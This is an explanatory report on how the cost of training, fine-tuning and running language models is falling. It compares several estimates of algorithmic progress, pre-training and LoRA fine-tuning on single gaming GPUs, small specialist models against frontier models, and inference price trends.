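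Most of the missing gain came from the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so algorithms improved enormously over those years for frontier models but far less for small ones. The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on model size, and rates from frontier models probably overstate how fast training gets cheaper for a hobbyist.

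### General estimates, from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two things. Catch-up progress is how fast the computing needed for some ability falls after a model first reaches it. The GPT-2 case shows only this kind. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of computing. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

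Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate is based on language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures performance by how well they predict text after pre-training. The data are consistent with halving times from 5 to 14 months, or yearly reductions by a factor of 5.3 to 1.8. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* still puts the yearly fall in development cost at a factor of 3.

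*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates: a guess of a factor of about 4 a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a factor of about 3 from *The Price of Progress*. The latter paper derives its figure from the price of using models, which can fall without training getting any cheaper, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure ability more broadly by combining scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. No single benchmark works for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The paper gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one for its difficulty. A model's expected score then follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the two.

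To separate methods from computing, they assumed that

- capability = k × log(training computing) + software quality.

The constant k measures how much capability a developer gains from more computing alone. It can be estimated from models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same methods. Any growth in capability that the extra computing doesn't explain counts as better software. By this method, the training computing needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. That estimate depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models in Meta's Llama families. When Ho and colleagues compared models of equal capability directly, they found yearly reductions ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

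The figures of 3 and 6 differ partly because text prediction measures only gains from pre-training, while benchmark scores also include gains from fine-tuning and from teaching models to reason step by step.

An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2025 gave much higher figures for catch-up. It used models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train them, and an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the analysis fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less computing than any before them. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year by the median over all levels, and almost 60-fold by a weighted average.

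Such a method is very sensitive to odd models, as two of its levels show:

- One line starts with Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 and ends a year later around EXAONE 4.0, a model with just 1.2 billion parameters. It gives a saving of 210 times a year, but hardly anyone would find those two models equally useful.
- Another starts with Grok 3, which needed an unusual amount of computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and nobody improves training methods that much in a week.

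Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the weighted average to 44 but doesn't change the median. The ability level roughly matching the original GPT-4 has one of the longest records, with eight successive record-holders over 28 months, and shows a rate of 8.6 times a year.

Newer models also have advantages on these tests that have little to do with cheaper training. Benchmark tuning and data contamination may have raised their scores more than those of older models. Many are also reasoning models, which need less training to reach a given score partly because they use more computation per answer. For instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but generated so many more tokens that it cost more to use.

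The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The last column gives the cost of matching a $10 million training run two years later if chip prices stay the same.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Saving per year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to nanochat | Score on 22 benchmarks | 2 times | $2.5 million |
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | Accuracy of text prediction | 3 times | $1.1 million |
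| Ho and colleagues | Capability index | 6 times | $280,000 |
| LessWrong, median | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 times | $39,000 |
| LessWrong, weighted average | Average of ten benchmarks | 60 times | $2,800 |

The last row is hard to believe as a general rule. At nanochat's prices, $2,800 is enough to rent eight H100s for about five days. Even the analysis's author gave a best guess of a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

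For a developer who trains from raw text, the best-supported estimate is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of all-round ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. The cost probably falls by a factor of more than 6 each year for a developer who only needs to match an older model's benchmark scores and can train on newer models' outputs.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published data suggesting that pre-training has recently begun to improve much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

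According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the third model.

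Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A seven times faster fall in loss doesn't mean that training costs fall seven times faster, because OpenAI could have lowered the loss by using more computing instead of better methods. In the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would then take nearly 40 times as much computing. That figure is only a rough guide, since the exponent comes from older models and ordinary web text, but a large company could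 easily have increased its computing that much since GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods without knowing how much computing each model used.

OpenAI's recovery from a delay may also explain the timing. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is mostly OpenAI catching up and shouldn't last.

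The data fit that account fairly well. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over that period, OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training and reasoning.

Some of the flat stretch could come from OpenAI's measurement method. With GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can go up even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its models improved more before 2026 than the curve suggests, and the later acceleration is smaller than it appears. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement problem, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

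Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December, also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving science problems by being rewarded for good results.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). So the cost of reaching a given benchmark score would probably keep falling even if pre-training stopped improving.

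### Why frontier training still gets more expensive

None of these savings has made frontier training cheaper. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If each dollar also buys about 1.4 times as much computing every year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds, a frontier developer gets the equivalent of about ten times as much computing each year. A company that kept its budget flat would get only about four times as much and would soon fall behind.

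Other developers can catch up cheaply partly because of this spending. Frontier developers pay for many of the experiments that show which methods work, and their models grade and generate training data for smaller models. If frontier developers stopped building larger models, followers would still benefit from cheaper chips and open research but would have no better models to learn from.

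## Training and adapting models on one machine

The $73 run that matched GPT-2 used a rented server with eight H100 chips. A single gaming card can do the same job in less than a week. Larger runs quickly become impractical because the arithmetic grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less arithmetic, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it fit in a gaming card's memory.

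### Pre-training on a gaming card

The GPT-2-level run with nanochat took about 24 H100-hours. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) lists peak 16-bit speeds of 989 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 and 165 trillion for an RTX 4090, so the gaming card is about a sixth as fast. If it reaches the same share of its peak speed as the H100s did, the run would take one RTX 4090 about 24 × 6 = 144 hours, or six days.

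LLMQ, a program that Schultheis and Alistarh wrote for training on gaming cards, wastes less compute. On an RTX 4090 it trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 14,000 tokens per second, or about 126 trillion useful FLOP per second. At that speed the GPT-2-level run would take four days.

A real attempt produced a much worse result. Bl4ckd09, in *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, describes training a 910-million-parameter nanochat model for 465 hours on an RTX 4070 with 12 GB of memory. This card has a little over a third of the RTX 4090's speed, so the simple estimate gives 17 days, close to the actual 19. But the model reached only 59% of GPT-2's score. Another 133 hours of training improved its predictions on the training text but lowered its benchmark score, a typical sign of overfitting. The estimate of a few days is therefore valid only if the training recipe works as well on a small card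 as Karpathy's does on eight H100s.

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090 gaming cards. Across 15 benchmarks, the model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. The run took 22,514 card-hours, so one card would have needed 2.6 years.

Nvidia's driver prevents gaming cards from sending data directly to each other, so the data has to go through the PC's main memory. A modified driver let the eight cards in a server exchange data almost twice as fast. Even so, each card's speed fell from 238 to 192 trillion FLOP per second when the team went from its initial 24 cards to 96.

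Luo and colleagues put the cost of pre-training at $6,900, or $0.31 per card-hour, by spreading the cost of their machines and electricity over five years. The figure excludes data preparation, trial runs and salaries. This is very low for pre-training, but Qwen2.5-1.5B is free to download.

Most people who run models at home want something far more capable. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, notes that developers train today's leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the FLOP rule gives

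- 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion = 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about 160,000 times as much as the GPT-2-level run. A single RTX 4090 doesn't have the memory to train such a model, but Schultheis and Alistarh measured 2,200 tokens per second for this size on four of them. At that speed four cards would need about 520 years, which is nearly 2,100 years of work for one card. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would reduce it to about 1,300 years.

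| Training run | FLOP | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 hour (RTX 4090) |
| GPT-2-level model | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 to 6 days (RTX 4090) |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 2 × 10²¹ | 4 months (RTX 4090, 8-bit) |
| Puro-2B | 2 × 10²² | 2.6 years (RTX 5090, 8-bit) |
| 32 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²⁴ | 2,100 years (RTX 4090) |

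Better methods will shorten these times, but not soon enough to matter much. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year, by 2033 an RTX 4090 could train the equivalent of that 32-billion-parameter model in about a year. By then people will presumably be able to download much better models.

Pre-training at home therefore makes sense mainly for learning how it works and for research on very small models. Fine-tuning is the kind of training that can move to the home. An RTX 4090 takes about an hour to make one fine-tuning pass over ten million tokens, or about 7 million words, which is more than most individuals or small companies have in carefully prepared examples.

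### The memory that training needs

For fine-tuning, memory is usually a bigger obstacle than time. To run a model, a machine needs 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits. Training every parameter with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which records how the error would change if the parameter changed;
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, because many adjustments are so small that a 16-bit number would round them away;
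- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients.

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB, four times the memory of an RTX 5090. Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Their size depends on the length of the text and how many examples the card processes at once.

Software can get around part of this memory limit. LLMQ stores Adam's averages in 16 bits, does without the 32-bit copy, and moves most of the data to the PC's main memory, fetching each layer when the card needs it. This lets a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card, train all of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 1,400 tokens per second. The PC also needs about 54 GB of main memory, which is expensive in 2026. The largest model that Schultheis and Alistarh trained on a single RTX 4090 had 14 billion parameters.

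### How LoRA works

Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021. It avoids most of the memory cost by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small correction to them. For one weight matrix, the steps are:

1. Freeze the matrix W. A typical one has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers.
2. Choose a small number r, called the rank, and create two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W.
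3. Use W + (α/r)BA wherever the model used W, where α is a constant that sets the size of the correction.
4. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
5. Train only A and B.

At r = 16, A and B together contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. But this limits BA to a sum of 16 simple patterns, so LoRA works well only if the new task needs a fairly simple change to the model.

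After training, the user can add the correction to W, which leaves a model of the same size and speed as the original. The user can instead keep A and B in a separate file, called an adapter, and load a different adapter for each task. By Thinking Machines' parameter counts, a rank-16 adapter covering every layer of Llama 3.1-8B has about 44 million parameters and takes up less than 100 MB.

LoRA also reduces computation. Thinking Machines calculates that it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the FLOP used in full training, because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which make up a third of the work in full training.

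### QLoRA and the new memory sum

LoRA still has to keep the frozen model in memory. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues published in 2023, stores the frozen parameters in 4 bits and trains a more precise adapter on top. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a rank-16 adapter, the memory before activations is roughly:

| Method | Model's parameters | Gradients, optimiser and adapter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
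| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 17 GB |
| QLoRA | 4 GB | 0.7 GB | 5 GB |

Real programs use somewhat more memory, partly because they leave some layers at 16 bits. Still, the job can run on a 24 GB card with LoRA, and on much cheaper cards with QLoRA. The 32-billion-parameter model that would take two thousand years to pre-train needs about 16 GB at 4 bits, so a 24 GB RTX 4090 has room to fine-tune it on fairly short texts.

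QLoRA could already handle much larger models in 2023. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, notes that QLoRA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in about 24 hours on one 48 GB card. QLoRA is no faster than LoRA, because the card must unpack the 4-bit numbers before using them.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

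Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The company sells a fine-tuning service that uses LoRA, so it has an interest in the result, but its experiments were unusually careful, with a separate search for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in every setting. With these rates, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and ended at the same loss.

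This requires the adapter to cover all layers, while many earlier projects applied it only to attention. LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, so reusing the old setting gives poor results. Its results also suffer more than those of full fine-tuning when each training step processes many examples.

The adapter must also be large enough for the data. Thinking Machines cites research showing that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and it estimates that a typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. At those rates, a rank-16 adapter with 44 million parameters could memorise about 88 million tokens. This is plenty for most fine-tuning, which doesn't require memorising the text. It is far too few for pre-training on trillions of tokens, so LoRA can't be used to avoid the two thousand years that pre-training would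 take.

Other researchers have had more trouble with LoRA. *ChronoLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write code for physics simulations. On one measure of similarity to the correct code, LoRA raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77, while full fine-tuning raised it to 0.82. On three other measures, the LoRA version did worse than the model without fine-tuning. The paper reports that LoRA needed more trial and error, which fits Thinking Machines' finding about learning rates, but the task may also have needed a more complicated change than the adapter allowed.

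LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so models that do equally well on the target task may behave differently on others. Newer variants, such as the one Tastan describes in *LoFT*, are designed to imitate full fine-tuning more closely and substantially narrow the remaining gap.

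### Reinforcement learning on one card

LoRA is especially well suited to reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of the example answer provides information, but in the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a whole answer of perhaps thousands of tokens gets a single reward, which carries about one bit. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

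Producing all those attempts is the harder part on a small machine, because the card has to generate many long answers at once and each needs its own KV cache. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters this way on one 40 GB A100, an older data-centre chip. *QeRL* (2025) combined LoRA with 4-bit weights to train a 32-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB H100. Both chips have more memory than any gaming card, so an RTX 4090 owner would probably have to use smaller models or shorter answers.

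### Small specialists against large general models

Several studies compare small fine-tuned models with frontier models that received instructions but no training for the task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) tests relation extraction, in which the model reads a sentence with two marked names and states how they are related, such as employer and employee. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes a model trained at IBM to recognise when a user's question is ambiguous and needs a follow-up question. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tests how well models sort Reddit posts by mental-health condition.

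| Study | Fine-tuned model | Its score | Frontier models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christou and Tsoumakas | 0.5 billion parameters | 0.83 | GPT-5.4: 0.69; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.66 |
| He and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | 96.6% | GPT-4o: 79.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.1% |
| Huynh and Pham | 3 billion parameters | 0.812 | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.846; GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.806 |

He and colleagues report accuracy. The other scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

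Much of what the small models learn is a particular dataset's conventions for answers, so their wins don't show that they understand language better. Christou and Tsoumakas counted an answer as correct only if it matched the dataset's label exactly, and they gave the frontier models no worked examples. An older kind of language model that can only classify text also beat both frontier models after training on the task.

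*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories, but by only 7.4 points on real documents from outside the benchmark. Fine-tuning improved the choice of main category by 8.7 points and adherence to the list of subcategories by 29.2 points. An earlier study found that frontier models did well on a related task that accepted loosely formatted answers.

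Sticking to a format is still valuable if another program has to read the output, and some of the gain is in judgement rather than formatting. In IBM's test, GPT-5.6 Sol identified 93.3% of the truly ambiguous questions, slightly more than the small model's 91.3%. But it asked for clarification on about half of the questions that only looked ambiguous, compared with 4% for the small model. IBM's 3,509 training examples included 742 of these misleading cases, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy on borderline questions.

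### How small a specialist can be, and what it costs

In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues at Mastercard (2026) looked for the smallest model that could replace the one they use to extract shop names, addresses and other details from garbled card-transaction records. They fine-tuned models on 6,125 labelled examples. The 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 96.8%, and the best 4-billion-parameter model reached 96.6%. The score was still 94.8% at 0.8 billion parameters but fell to 87.4% at 270 million. The best model without fine-tuning scored 75.8%.

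These scores are slightly inflated because Huang and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the test data. The differences between sizes are still informative, and they suggest that going beyond 4 billion parameters adds little on such a task. Larger models can even do worse. At IBM, a fine-tuned model with 20 billion parameters scored 90.1%, well below the 3-billion-parameter model from another family.

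The computing is cheap. Mastercard's 23 training runs took about 462 hours, or about 20 hours each, on one DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop with 128 GB of shared memory. Christou and Tsoumakas needed 16 to 22 hours per run on a single RTX 4090. Running at its full 450 watts for 22 hours, that card uses about 10 kWh, which costs less than $2 at typical American household prices.

People's time costs far more. Human experts labelled all of Mastercard's roughly 8,000 records, and IBM's annotators reviewed the ambiguous questions one by one. Someone who wants a specialist model for a new task usually has to produce a few thousand reliable examples first, while a frontier model needs only a written instruction.

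### Where the small model loses

In the anxiety test, the fine-tuned model scored 3.4 points below Claude Sonnet 5. It scored slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna, but only because Huynh and Pham marked Luna wrong on the 15% of posts where its answer matched none of the permitted labels. The 3-billion-parameter model also scored below a 110-million-parameter text classifier, which reached 0.831. The classifier had about three times as many training posts, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for simple classification.

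The fine-tuned model had also learned a shortcut, relying on the names of the conditions. Huynh and Pham took the posts and their labels from Reddit forums, and 69% of the posts from the anxiety forum contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted these names from all posts, the fine-tuned model's score dropped from 0.812 to 0.559, while Luna's dropped only from 0.806 to 0.720. A tool for spotting anxiety early is most useful for people who haven't yet named their problem, and the fine-tuned model would be a poor choice for them despite its good score on the ordinary test.

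But some specialist models do perform well outside their training data. He and colleagues tested another of their small models on conversations about banking and telecommunications, which were not in its training examples, and it still outperformed the general models.

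## The falling price of an answer of a given quality

Inference is the cost that matters to most users, and cloud providers price it per million tokens. Reasoning models use many more tokens per question, so researchers track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score instead of the price per token. Recent estimates of how much this cost falls each year range from about twofold to thirtyfold, largely because some researchers follow the cheapest model and others the whole market.

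### Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the trend for Epoch AI with his colleague Luke Emberson. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score on a benchmark, the method is roughly:

1. List the models that had reached the score by a given date.
2. Calculate what each costs per question, from the tokens it uses and the price per token.
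3. Keep the cheapest.
4. Repeat for later dates and see how fast the lowest cost falls.

Since 2023, the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen by an average of about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of what it was (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye (2026) report the variation around this average in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

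| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19-fold |
| A score that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

If the fall slows steadily from the fourth row to the fifth, the price of a newly reached score drops about 350-fold in the first two years and 5-fold or less in the third. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of ability can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive. The 13-fold average therefore overstates how fast the price falls for an ability that has been on the market for years.

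Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. An OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025 reached that score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of decline, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time.

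Roodman and Bye call the January model o3, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April. The price of 30 cents per question fits o3 better. It would have bought about 7,500 output tokens at o3's price of $40 per million, but about 68,000 at o3-mini's launch price of $4.40. The study's main threshold also fits o3 better. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives it as 81.25%, the score of a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. By OpenAI's own figures, o3 passed that threshold and o3-mini fell just short. Roodman and Bye therefore probably have the right model but the wrong date, in which case the 725-fold drop took only about 15 months.

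The price of a single task can also stay flat for a long time. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, changed little from 2025 until they dropped sharply in mid-2026. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to what one kind of work will cost next quarter.

### Separating algorithms from chips and profit margins

*The Price of Progress*, by a team at MIT, covers April 2024 to November 2025. The team took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted the equation

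- log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time,

where the logit of a score s is log(s ÷ (1 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient c shows how the price changes over time for models with equal scores. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer watching costs would ignore it.

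A price can fall because providers accept less profit, because chips get cheaper, or because a model needs less computing. To remove the effect of profit, the team looked only at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can host one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The team then divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware to remove the effect of cheaper chips. The table gives the yearly fall with 90% intervals.

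| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The team uses the last column to estimate that algorithms make inference about three times cheaper each year. "Algorithms" here means everything except chips and profit, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

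The choice of hardware correction makes little difference to the result. The team assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. In the Epoch AI estimate they cite, performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. The newer figure for data-centre chips would mean dividing by 1.49. All three divisors give results between 3.1 and 3.6.

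The choice of models matters much more. When the team included every open model, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, less than cheaper chips alone should have produced, and 2.7-fold a year on AIME. The threefold estimate therefore applies to the most cost-effective open models, and a typical new release may not offer the same saving.

Using open models to exclude profit also assumes that hosting is competitive. In an earlier post on this work, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noted that prices for the same open model vary a lot between providers, partly because some charge more for faster answers. Using the lowest price reduces this problem.

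### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That study measured the price per token, so it did not account for the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. *The Price of Progress* attributes its lower figures to counting those tokens, to including far more models, and to starting in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period.

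Roodman's 13-fold estimate covers the cost of a whole question, so the mix of scores, rather than token use, probably explains why it is still higher than the MIT study's. In the MIT data, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest, so an average depends heavily on which scores it includes. The two studies are also closer than they look, because 13-fold is well inside the MIT interval for AIME and only just above the one for GPQA Diamond.

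Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall across the whole market. The study matches 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores, estimates a single measure of quality for each model, and tracks the price per token at constant quality. That price fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, which means it roughly halved each year (e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48). The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

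CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, also uses the cost per task but finds a thirtyfold drop in one year. Both results can be right. CatalystNeuro tracks the price of each level of capability, which falls whenever a cheaper model reaches that level, while Zhu's index also reflects many models a cost-conscious buyer would avoid.

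Customers get the large savings only by changing models. Zhu compared each model's price with its own earlier price, as statistical agencies do for software, and found a fall of only 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. A company that built a product on one model in early 2025 and never switched has probably saved very little.

### From a price to the cost of finished work

Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies make losses, so investors are paying for part of the price fall. This affects the level of prices more than the long trend. A constant subsidy lowers every price in the same proportion and leaves the rate of decline unchanged. If a provider instead went from keeping 80% of its price as gross profit to selling at half of cost, that change alone would cut its price 10-fold. But at 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Without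 that change, they would still fall about 220-fold, or 6-fold a year.

The same change in pricing could explain most of a 13-fold drop within a single year. This is a more serious problem for interpreting the very fast early falls, and for predicting that they will continue after prices reach cost.

Benchmark scores may also improve more than the answers people need. Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination and found that the models' ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly price trend changed by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that a price trend based on the same benchmarks is sound.

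Even very high scores don't guarantee usable work. A November 2026 report listed among Epoch AI's *Publications* tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also needs retries, software around the model and a person who approves the result. If somebody checks every attempt and discards the wrong ones, then

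- cost per correct answer = (price per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that are correct.

If a model is right three times in four, and a person paid $30 an hour takes one minute to check each answer, checking costs 50 cents per attempt. At the GPQA Diamond prices, a correct answer then costs $1.07 when the model charges 30 cents per attempt, and 67 cents when it charges $0.0004. The 725-fold fall in the model's price therefore cuts the total cost of a correct answer by only 37%. The saving is far larger where a program can do the checking, as with code that has good automatic tests.

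### Is long reasoning a lasting expense?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that recent progress had made AI more expensive to use, and that this would last. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of reasoning, and the older model scored slightly below it. He attributed this gap at equal length to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

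Longer reasoning accounted for 92% of the gain on AIME, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. On those problems, the model used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each use cost up to 30 times as much.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates from the slopes of OpenAI's published charts that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much inference or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord therefore considers more training a poor substitute for longer reasoning. Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. Ord expected them to run out of cheap increases soon, after which models would improve mainly by reasoning for longer, which adds to the cost of every answer.

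Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed that a new ability can be expensive at first but doubted that it stays expensive. Developers can train smaller models on a large model's reasoning, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

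Denain estimated that the price of an answer of a given quality generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. He thought the trend might slow, because a model below a certain size may never become a good general agent. He also warned that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

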